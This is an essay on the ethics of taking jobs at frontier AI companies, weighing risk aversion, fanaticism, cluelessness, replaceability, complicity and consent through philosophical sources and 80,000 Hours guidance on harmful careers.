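Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went into finance to earn money to give away, and said that altruists should be close to neutral about risk. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a hypothetical game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing, as long as the new Earth doubled the value.

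Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds, the player has about a 1 in 840 chance of owning 1,024 Earths, and otherwise has nothing. The expected value has risen by 22%, but all of that value comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. Someone who keeps playing for as long as the expected value rises will never stop, and will eventually lose everything.

Such bets are less attractive with real money than with imaginary Earths, because donors run out of excellent projects to fund. Todd thinks it reasonable to give up a guaranteed $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that anyone should give up a guaranteed $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. The expected value of the larger bet is also $2 billion, so it is a bad bet if the last few billion dollars do even slightly less good than the first.

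FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their money and about $8 billion was missing. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had been using customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Bankman-Fried's gambling was separate from his fraud. A risk-neutral trader can bet and lose his own fortune without deceiving anybody if he tells his investors what he is doing, but Bankman-Fried let customers believe that their deposits were safe. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he did not think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". That belief explains the fraud better than his attitude to risk does, though someone willing to lose everything may also worry less about getting caught.

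Some of the bets paid off. FTX had put about $500 million into Anthropic, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Most customers eventually recovered at least the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the bankruptcy. The good result doesn't change the fact that they had not agreed to the risk.

The collapse also shows that altruists' losses can be correlated. Many charities that expected money from FTX's foundation lost it in the same week. Groups that now rely on donations of Anthropic shares could also lose funding at the same time if the share price fell sharply, even if nobody had been dishonest.

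### Weighting bad outcomes more heavily

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion: wanting to avoid the worst states of the world, wanting to avoid the chance that one's own actions will achieve nothing or do harm, and being cautious about acting on unknown probabilities.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, for people who give bad outcomes extra weight. The ordinary expected value of a gamble with two outcomes is the value of the worse outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by its probability, *p*. Buchak replaces *p* with a function, *r*(*p*), that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%.

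Suppose a job changes the chance of catastrophe by an amount *d*, for the better with probability 0.6 and for the worse with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 0.6*d* − 0.4*d* = 0.2*d*, so someone who is neutral about risk takes it. Someone averse to risk in their own difference starts from the worse result, −*d*, and gives the improvement of 2*d* a weight of 0.6², or 0.36:

−*d* + 0.36 × 2*d* = −0.28*d*

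This person declines, and would want the chance of helping to be at least 71% before accepting.

Someone averse to risk in the state of the world reaches the opposite answer and accepts the job. For them, the bad outcome is the catastrophe itself, and the job lowers its overall probability by 0.2*d*. If the risk is 25% and *d* is 10 in a million, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 75% to 75.0002%. A higher chance of the better outcome is an improvement however risk-averse the person is. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², they even value the job at 0.3*d*, 50% more than a risk-neutral person does, because it reduces the chance of the outcome they most want to avoid.

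The difference-averse person's −0.28*d* also makes the job look better than it should, because it treats a change in probability as the final result. As Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, "either humanity is going to go extinct prematurely or it isn't", and the chance that one person changes which happens is tiny. If *d* is 10 in a million, the job has a 6 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 4 in a million chance of causing one. Applying the same weighting to those outcomes gives about −0.8*d*. Even a job that could only help, with a 10 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe, would count for a 100,000th of its expected value.

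The difference-averse person's choice also depends on where they start. Suppose they already have the job, so they judge quitting by how it changes things compared with staying. Quitting has a 40% chance of improving the odds by *d* and a 60% chance of worsening them by *d*. With the same weighting, quitting is worth

−*d* + 0.16 × 2*d* = −0.68*d*

and they stay. They would decline the job from outside and refuse to leave it from inside, with the same beliefs about its effects. An engineer who feels cautious about both joining and leaving should suspect that the caution is about being responsible for a change, since the world would be no safer for it.

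### Wanting to make a difference

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that benevolence is a desire for the world to be better, and that this can conflict with the desire to be the one who improves it. In one example, Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a drowning child because she wants to be the rescuer, although a man beside her could do it more safely. A researcher who insists on taking a safety job that the runner-up would do better makes a similar mistake.

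Their main target is aversion to risk in one's own difference. They imagine a coin toss that affects how good the world will be:

| Choice | Value of the world if heads | Value of the world if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + *x* |

Without either option, the world's value is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 on either result. Option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + *x* on tails. The world therefore has even chances of 10 and 20 under A, and even chances of 10 and something above 20 under B, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose B. A person who is averse to risk in the difference they make chooses A if *x* is small enough. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², they choose A even when *x* is 19, although B would then give the world even chances of 10 and 39.

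Several people with this attitude can also do worse together than they needed to. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which saves two lives at a small cost, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, one of them is certain to save four people and the other nobody. If the small cost is as bad as losing half a life, each values the safe project at 1.5 and, with the same weighting as before, the risky one at 0.25 × 4 = 1. They therefore both choose the safe project and achieve the equivalent of three lives saved, when they could have been sure of saving four.

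AI safety researchers could easily face this choice. Suppose one research method works only if advanced models reason in words that people can read, and another works only if they don't. If every researcher avoids both methods for fear of wasting a career, nobody may be ready for either case. If they divide the work between the two methods, some will have wasted their careers, but the field will have a method that works.

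Greaves and colleagues do not claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. Someone might want it because it would give their life meaning, and a career spent on a risk that never materialised could feel wasted. But they doubt that people who seek meaning through benevolence can coherently defend the desire this way if acting on it makes the world worse.

The forum post *Better difference-making views* defends a modified version of the attitude. Among other changes, it suggests that people should not always compare their options with doing nothing. That would help the employee whose answer depended on whether they already had the job. The engineer has three offers and no obvious way of doing nothing, so it makes more sense to compare the offers with each other.

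Rio and Renzo could avoid the bad result by caring about the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues reply that there is then little reason to stop at two people. If Rio and Renzo care about the difference everyone makes, they are close to caring about the world itself.

### When caution argues against survival

Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that aversion to risk in the state of the world can weaken the case for preventing extinction, even though such aversion may seem the obvious attitude for someone who fears an AI catastrophe. Longtermists hold that improving humanity's long-term future is among the most urgent priorities, largely because that future could contain so many people. Pettigrew points out that it could also contain a vast amount of suffering.

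He imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life. Ten billion people living very happily for a billion years would be worth 10¹⁹, and he gives this a probability of 1 in 100,000. The same number living in misery for as long would be worth −10¹⁹, with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction within a century would be worth 10⁴, with a probability of 1%. A mediocre future would be worth 10¹¹ and has nearly all of the remaining 99%.

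An intervention that makes extinction slightly less likely makes all three other futures slightly more likely. In an expected value calculation, the happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one because it is 100 times as likely, so preventing extinction is clearly good. Pettigrew instead uses a risk function of *p* to the power 1.5. This is only moderate risk aversion, about that of a birdwatcher who prefers seeing 35 new species for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. With that function, the miserable future counts nearly five times as much as the happy one, so someone this risk-averse should prefer to hasten extinction.

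Pettigrew thinks the conclusion may apply even to people who are not risk-averse. He gives the example of a climber leading seven others on a dangerous ascent. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and she can't consult them. He thinks she should turn back, because people who make risky decisions for others should give extra weight to the views of the most cautious. Decisions about humanity's survival affect an enormous number of people, many of whom would be cautious.

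Pettigrew doesn't say anyone should act on this. Many readers will think the conclusion so absurd that one of the assumptions must be wrong, such as that goodness is total happiness minus total suffering, and he leaves open whether they are right. The conclusion also depends on his numbers. If the miserable future were 100 times less likely than he supposes, the same moderately risk-averse person would choose to prevent extinction.

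Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject Pettigrew's argument at several points. They suggest a more natural explanation for the intuition that the climber should turn back: going on would put people at risk of serious harm without their consent. They claim only that popular intuitions fit a duty to avoid such risks better than they fit Pettigrew's principle, not that the duty exists. They also doubt that anyone can follow the attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people will be. A parent might have to choose between having a cautious child with a risky life and, years later, a different, risk-loving child with a safe life. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude would favour having had the other.

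Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most useful objection for someone choosing a career is that a person who fears a long miserable future can work directly to prevent it. They mention permanent totalitarianism as one cause. Trying to hasten extinction might also make such a future more likely, since people would resist and the attempt would probably be violent.

The earlier conclusion that a risk-averse person should accept the safety job relied on the assumption that avoiding catastrophe leads to a good future. Someone persuaded by Pettigrew's worry should look more closely at which catastrophes a job prevents. Stopping a dictator from stealing a powerful model would help prevent both extinction and lasting oppression. Making an AI system more obedient might prevent it from killing everyone but make it more useful to a dictator.

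### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If a future of 10¹⁹ happy years counts in full, a minute chance of bringing it about can outweigh any ordinary good deed. Philosophers use the term *fanaticism* for preferring any chance of a large enough good, however small the chance, to the certainty of a modest one. Maximizing expected value implies fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

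It is surprisingly hard to avoid favouring tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit can repeatedly exchange it for one ten times as large, each time with 99% of the previous chance of success. Each exchange looks sensible, but the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 exchanges and about 1 in 540 million after 2,000. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive results. It can be *reckless* and recommend continuing however small the chance becomes. It can be *timid* and at some point refuse a slightly larger risk, however large the gain. Or it can recommend each exchange but deny that the last gamble is better than the original benefit, which breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

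Francis gives two everyday examples in *Summary*, an introduction to their paper. It would be too timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper for fear of being hit by a car. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark for a party to celebrate winning tomorrow's lottery. Most people fall somewhere between these, but the paradox shows that no consistent theory can be moderate about every possible gamble.

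Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless result in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that rejecting it leads to worse problems, such as making people's choices depend on distant events they can't affect. Others would treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Petra Kosonen thinks longtermism can survive even this, according to a summary of her paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*.

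Thresholds also work badly for careers. Suppose the engineer ignores any effect below one in a million. The engineer would then count the safety job's benefit of 10 in a million but ignore the 0.3 in a million of harm it does by speeding up AI. If the engineer instead decides month by month, each month's benefit is only about 0.2 in a million, so the engineer would ignore that too and have no reason to do the job in any month.

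Taking the engineer's safety job is not really fanaticism. Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and many people think voting is worth the trouble. The engineer's 1 in 100,000 chance is about 600 times as high. The donor in Greaves and colleagues' example of extinction prevention has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion.

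The job can also be worthwhile without a vast future. If only people alive today count, the engineer's 10-in-a-million reduction in risk is equivalent, in expectation, to saving 80,000 lives. The lowest published estimate in the previous section, 0.01 in a million, is still equivalent to saving 80. The probabilities are small only when each person is considered alone. If 1,500 people together lower the risk by five percentage points, it would be odd for each to treat their own contribution as zero.

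Fanaticism becomes dangerous when someone uses the size of the future to make up for a lack of evidence. A capabilities researcher might say that a one in a trillion chance of helping humanity settle other star systems justifies almost any harm along the way. But the researcher could just as easily have the same chance of preventing that future, and has no evidence about which chance is larger. Multiplying the difference between two such guesses by 10¹⁹ produces a huge number that depends entirely on the guesses.

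### When no precise probability seems right

The calculations so far assumed that the engineer could put the chance of helping at 60%. Someone else with the same evidence might say 45% or 70%, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about the consequences of an action. In *simple* cases, a person has no more reason to expect good side effects than bad ones. For example, the engineer's commute might delay a stranger, who then meets the mother of a future dictator or of a future peacemaker, and nobody can say which is more likely. Greaves thinks people can reasonably treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. In *complex* cases, such as the earlier dispute over human feedback, people have real reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no clear way to weigh them.

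*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes. If so, even the engineer's commute might be a reason for doubt. But this doubt would apply equally to almost everything anyone does, including staying at home, so it gives no particular reason to avoid AI companies.

One response to complex cases is to use a range of probabilities. If the chance that a job helps is somewhere between 45% and 70%, its expected value is somewhere between −0.1*d* and +0.4*d*. This is different from thinking that the job and its alternative are equally good, because then any slight improvement in the job would be enough reason to take it. With the range, an extra benefit of 0.05*d* only moves the expected value to between −0.05*d* and +0.45*d*, which still doesn't settle whether the job does good.

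Philosophers disagree about how to choose in such a case. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2021) explores the view that an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the range. On that view, the engineer may either take the job or decline it. A more cautious person might judge the job by its worst expected value and decline. Others take a weighted average of the best and worst expected values. With these numbers, they would accept the job if they gave the worst value less than 80% of the weight.

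Greaves and colleagues show that caution about unknown probabilities can also leave a group worse off. In their example, two people can each bet on a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls, or from one whose proportions are unknown. One person wins on red and the other on black. If both use the same urn, exactly one of them will win, and a win from the unknown urn saves slightly more lives. Both choosing the unknown urn would therefore be certain to save more lives than both choosing the other, but each may avoid it because their own chance of winning is unclear.

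Comparing jobs with each other can help, because some of the uncertainty affects them in the same way. Suppose the engineer has no idea whether faster AI is good or bad. The acceleration from the training job might do anything from lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million to raising it by 20 in a million, so nobody can tell whether the training job does good. The safety job causes a tenth as much acceleration, and its research removes between 2 and 20 in a million. Even in the case most favourable to the training job, the safety job comes out ahead by

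2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

in a million. The engineer can reject the training job without ever finding out whether faster AI is dangerous. This doesn't work if the safety research itself might do harm, because the lower end of its range could then fall below zero.

The choice between the safety team and the evaluator is harder because the earlier estimates put them only 1.7 in a million apart, far less than the uncertainty about either. More arithmetic won't help much, so the engineer can reasonably choose on other grounds, such as which job is easier to leave or would teach them more about whether the research works. If the engineer could resolve the uncertainty within a few months, a temporary position may be better than a final decision. If nobody is likely to resolve it before transformative AI arrives, waiting for a precise probability means doing something else in the meantime, which may do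 more harm or less good than either job.

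## Whether harmful work can be justified by its good effects

Even if a job's expected benefit outweighs its harm, some people would refuse it because they think the work itself is wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams described such a person, George, in a 1973 essay against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He has small children and poor health, and he can't find work. An older chemist offers him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that the research will continue without George, and the other candidate has no scruples and would do it with more zeal.

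A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. *Utilitarianism and Integrity*, a set of university course notes, distinguishes two objections Williams made to this reasoning. The first is that it makes George responsible for what the other chemist would do, as well as for his own actions. The second is that it threatens his integrity, because he must abandon one of his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

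Williams thought that utilitarians sometimes reach the right answer. In another of his examples, a traveller named Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot 20 captives. If Jim kills one captive himself, the captain will free the other 19. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but objected that utilitarianism makes the choice look easy.

Utilitarians can reply that the people whom the weapons might kill have far more at stake than George does, and would surely want him to take the job instead of a more zealous chemist. MacAskill adds that integrity can sometimes favour taking a job one hates. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have. He also argues that someone who opposes a kind of work only because it usually does harm is mistaken to refuse it when it would do good. These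 replies are much less persuasive to someone who thinks nobody should make such weapons.

A safety researcher at a frontier company is in a better position than George. George would do good only by being less productive than his rival, whereas the researcher does good by excelling at work that serves their own commitments.

George's best argument for taking the job is that the other candidate would do the work faster. The training engineer can't use this argument, because the engineer would probably build the model faster than the runner-up, which is a reason to refuse. The engineer could plan to work slowly, but that would mean deceiving the employer every day. The engineer also has two other job offers, while George has none.

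### "Someone else would do it, so I may"

People often use replaceability as a moral excuse. Spelled out, the argument is:

- If I refuse the job, somebody else will take it.
- That person would do at least as much harm as I would.
- So nobody is worse off because I took it.
- I would also do some good that the other person would not.
- It isn't wrong to make some people better off and nobody worse off.

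MacAskill uses similar reasoning to defend some "morally controversial" careers for people who would give much of their pay to charity. In his example, a graduate named Sophie could work at a petrochemical company. Because emissions harm everyone slightly, she leaves nobody worse off if she causes no more of them than her replacement would, and her donations make some people better off. He argues that the people she was supposedly harming would ask her to take the job if they understood this.

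Speeding up AI is like causing emissions because it affects everyone. If the training engineer added nothing to the risk, MacAskill's argument would apply. But a new worker usually enlarges the field somewhat. In the earlier example, adding half a researcher raised the chance of catastrophe by about 1.65 in a million, or about 13,000 expected deaths. People who understood this would ask the engineer to refuse the job, unless the engineer would do enough good to outweigh the harm.

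Sometimes a worker does no more harm than a replacement would, but harms different people. MacAskill's example is a trader who speculates on wheat and so makes food prices less stable for the poor. He compares this to bombing an ammunition factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. He thinks such harm can be acceptable if it is an unintended side effect and the benefit is much larger, so saving 101 people would not justify killing 100 civilians. The training engineer doesn't intend a catastrophe either, but their task is to increase the capabilities that make the model dangerous.

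The most doubtful step is the claim that an act can't be wrong if it leaves nobody worse off. A contract killer can't excuse a murder by showing that a rival would have committed it for the same fee. MacAskill accepts this and excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as contract killer or concentration camp guard, partly because the moral reasons against them are much stronger. So even he doesn't treat replaceability as a sufficient excuse, and the argument depends on whether AI work belongs among the careers he excludes. An AI engineer differs from a contract killer in an important way, because the engineer isn't trying to kill anyone. But an engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone also differs from most petrochemical engineers, who don't believe this about their own industry's product.

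MacAskill's strongest example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an evil organisation has to explain why Schindler was right to do so. But he deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, so the Nazis got less from him than they would have from a replacement. His example fits Shlegeris's ten people, who stay at a careless company to install safeguards, better than it fits an engineer who makes training faster and hopes to do good later.

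80,000 Hours thinks that if work is harmful overall, there is "a strong common-sense moral case" against doing it, even if it would get done anyway. This matches Williams's view that people have a special responsibility for their own actions.

### Degrees of complicity

People can be involved in wrongdoing to different degrees. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) describe complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. They distinguish it from doing wrong jointly, as gang members do when they rob a bank together. The main factors in their assessment include how much the contribution matters, what the person knew or should have known, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

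Lepora and Goodin's account of contribution helps explain why replaceability is a poor excuse. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment, none of them makes a difference, because the other three would have killed him anyway. But each shot is *potentially essential*, since it would have mattered if the other guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could expect beforehand. They call a contribution more *central* when the wrong depends on it in a larger share of likely scenarios. If a wrong could happen in four equally likely ways and needs a person's help in one of them, the share is a quarter. A willing replacement lowers this share, but rarely to zero.

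To apply this to AI, suppose it is wrong for a company to build superintelligence at the present level of risk. Someone who thinks a careful company is right to build it will reject this assumption, and so won't see working there as complicity in a wrong.

| Job | Contribution | Knowledge of the danger | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | Direct, though others could often do the work | Usually high | Wants a more capable model |
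| Safety researcher | Rarely needed to build the model, but sometimes needed to release it | Usually highest | Wants a safer model, and perhaps a successful company |
| Recruiter | Indirect, but can bring in many engineers | Varies, but easy to acquire | Wants the company to grow |
| Chip designer | Remote, but helps careful and careless companies | Often lower | Usually just wants better chips |

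The training engineer is the most deeply involved, and may be more than complicit, because if the wrong is building the model, the people who train it are committing it together. Lepora and Goodin also distinguish people who make a plan from those who only carry it out, but a scientist who builds part of a nuclear bomb to someone else's specification, purely for pay, is still complicit in producing it. Likewise, an engineer can't avoid blame just by leaving strategy to the chief executive.

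Safety researchers have the best purpose, but they also know the most, so they cannot plead ignorance. Their contribution to any harm is small if the company would release the model anyway, but it could be essential if a partial fix persuades managers to release a model they would otherwise have held back.

Many other people's choices come between a recruiter's work and a catastrophe, which reduces the recruiter's responsibility. But a recruiter who brings ten average researchers into the field adds about ten times as much risk as one of them does. It is worse if the recruiter reassures worried candidates with claims the recruiter hasn't checked, because Lepora and Goodin hold people responsible for what they could and should have found out.

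A chip designer may have no idea which models the chips will train. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a blog post that applies their framework to technology, describes a similar case in which a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to later abuses but may not be to blame for them. The designer is more responsible if the employer knowingly sells to a reckless developer. Lepora and Goodin imagine a scientist who sells the same bomb component to two governments, one of which tests the bomb at sea while the other drops it on civilians. They think selling to the second government is worse, other things being equal.

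*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* turns the assessment into a formula:

blame = *R* × *B* × *C* + *R* × *S*

Here *R* is the person's responsibility, *B* the badness of the wrong, *C* the size of the contribution and *S* the extent of the shared purpose. Someone forced to take part has an *R* of zero and bears no blame. Someone with good intentions may have an *S* of zero but can still be to blame for the contribution. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the formula shows why a small contribution to human extinction might matter more than a large contribution to an ordinary wrong.

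Complicity can still be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in neighbouring countries, where they took control, stole aid and used the refugees as human shields. Aid agencies knew their supplies strengthened these men. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies were complicit but right to provide medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic. They think agencies should refuse to help when their complicity would do more harm than their aid would do good.

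The safety researcher's position is similar, since the company may benefit from the same work that protects the public. But unlike doctors in a cholera camp, who can see patients recover, the researcher may never know whether the work helped anyone. Lepora and Goodin would still call the lesser evil an evil. On that view, a researcher who is right to take the job should not feel entirely innocent, and has a particular duty to be honest about what the company is doing.

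### Risks that nobody agreed to

In the earlier example, the training job raised the chance of catastrophe by 3.3 in a million. Few people would notice such a small change in their own risk of dying, but across all 8 billion people it amounts to about 26,000 expected deaths. The people put at risk were not asked for their consent.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* uses a poker game to explain why consent matters. It is fair to win money from a friend who chose to play, but not by cheating, and perhaps not if the friend is addicted. Patients similarly accept that a doctor may make a mistake. Bostrom compared humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. But the patient can refuse, and a surgeon may not operate on a stranger who has not consented just because the odds are good.

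Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, because it would forbid driving near pedestrians. Societies allow driving because the law limits how people do it, insurers compensate victims and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Governments have only begun to make comparable rules for frontier AI, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. Delaying AI also affects people who haven't agreed to the delay, including sick people who would gladly accept the risk for a chance at a cure. A more realistic standard would be to require a public decision by governments that voters can hold to account.

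The safety researcher has less need of people's consent, because the job in the example lowers everyone's risk by 9.7 in a million overall, and the people who bear its small harm also get its larger benefit. The training engineer imposes a risk on everyone, but only the engineer receives the salary and stock.

Carlsmith has stated the objection to AI companies as strongly as many of their critics. When he announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that private companies should never be able to put everyone alive in so much danger. He included Anthropic, which he thought had a serious chance of causing, or playing an important part in, human extinction or disempowerment. He said that everyone who chooses to work there should face this.

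He reconciles this with his job by separating what a wiser world would allow from what Anthropic and its staff should do in this one. This is consistent, since someone can believe that private prisons should not exist and still work as a doctor in one because the prisoners need a doctor. The defence is weaker if having a doctor lets the prison take more inmates, just as having a safety team may lead a company to release a more dangerous model.

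A reader asked Carlsmith why he had not signed a public statement that several employees of frontier companies had signed. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. Carlsmith replied that he supported the right kind of global ban and might still sign, but had not worked out what public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. He was therefore more certain that companies lack the right to impose this risk than about who could give them that right.

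### If everyone chose alike

Another moral test is to consider what would happen if everyone in the same position made the same choice. It stops people from excusing themselves because their own share of the harm is tiny. In the earlier model, 1,000 researchers each brought transformative AI forward by only a few hours, but together they brought it forward by about 140 days. If a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, together they raise it by about 0.38 points, or about 31 million expected deaths.

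Another test is to ask what would happen if everyone who fears an AI catastrophe made the same choice. The result depends on how one describes the choice, but a safety job passes much more easily than a job training models. If they all did safety research wherever it was most useful, the world would probably be safer. If they all built AI at whichever company they considered most careful, they could end up at several companies racing each other, since people disagree about which company that is. The founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic thought they would be more responsible than the alternatives.

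Carlsmith considers how the test applies to companies and replies that some of Anthropic's competitors would race regardless. He concedes that some decision theories might imply that Anthropic should do what those competitors would do if they had better values, but he finds this approach less natural.

His reply is a good answer to the claim that the race would end if Anthropic stopped, but it is less convincing as an answer to the moral question. A student may refuse to cheat in an exam because taking an unfair advantage is wrong, even if they know that others will cheat. The student, however, risks only a lower grade. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's withdrawal would make a catastrophe more likely can reasonably ask why everyone else should face that greater risk for the sake of its principles.

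The reply is also weaker for individual employees than for companies, because even a company whose leaders are determined to race may employ many people who aren't. At least one Anthropic employee would probably have quit capabilities work if enough people at other labs had agreed to do the same. The July letter about the pace of AI research did not commit its signatories to resign, but worried employees now have less reason to believe that few people at rival companies share their fears.

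### Published guidance on harmful jobs

80,000 Hours first published its guidance on harmful jobs in June 2017, four years after MacAskill's paper appeared online. MacAskill co-wrote the guidance, which is more cautious than his paper. 80,000 Hours advises people not to take a job that directly causes serious harm, even if they expect to do more good overall. Its list of jobs to avoid includes weapons development, which would probably rule out George's laboratory, although the authors warn that they haven't researched the list thoroughly.

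80,000 Hours gives several reasons for this caution. Harmful work may violate people's rights. It can damage a worker's character and reputation, and encourage others to take similar jobs without trying to do any good. The worker has probably overestimated the benefits, especially if the job brings money, influence or status. And a similar job can often do almost as much good with less harm, like the one the evaluator offered the engineer.

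Another reason is moral uncertainty. Even someone who believes that only consequences matter should allow for the chance of being wrong. The guidance cites a survey of 931 professional philosophers in which only 24% accepted or leaned towards that view.

80,000 Hours still allows exceptions. It suggests that harm may be acceptable if the benefits are about 100 times as large, though people who care mostly about consequences might accept ten times and people with stricter views might demand 1,000 times. It gives these figures as its rough impression of what philosophers think, assuming the sizes of the benefits and harms are known. For smaller ratios, it asks whether the harm is a means to the benefit, whether the people harmed have consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If the harm is only a side effect and raises none of these concerns, benefits two to five times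 as large may be enough.

In the earlier example, the safety job does about 33 times as much good as harm (10 in a million against 0.3 in a million). That ratio doesn't settle the matter for everyone, so the engineer has to answer the other questions too. The acceleration is a side effect of the work, which favours taking the job. People haven't consented to the acceleration, but each of them is safer overall. The case for the job is much weaker if the company will use the research to justify a reckless release.

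Capabilities work done as preparation for safety work has a far worse ratio of benefit to harm. Even if the engineer were certain to switch, the benefit would be only three times the harm. The engineer would also be imposing the harm now, without anyone's consent, for a benefit that depends on keeping a promise years later.

80,000 Hours is wary of plans to gain skills through harmful work, because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions. It recommends trying hard to find another way to gain them. But it doesn't rule out such plans entirely, because almost everything people do carries some risk of harm and it considers an absolute ban "too extreme and dogmatic".

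80,000 Hours also advises people on how to act once they have a job, ruling out fraud, violent protest, dishonesty for the sake of a good cause, and covering up wrongdoing by someone whose work is important. For example, a respected colleague might hide a bad test result to protect a safety team's influence. By this standard, a researcher on the team should refuse to help hide the result, even if they believe that exposing the colleague would make a catastrophe slightly more likely.
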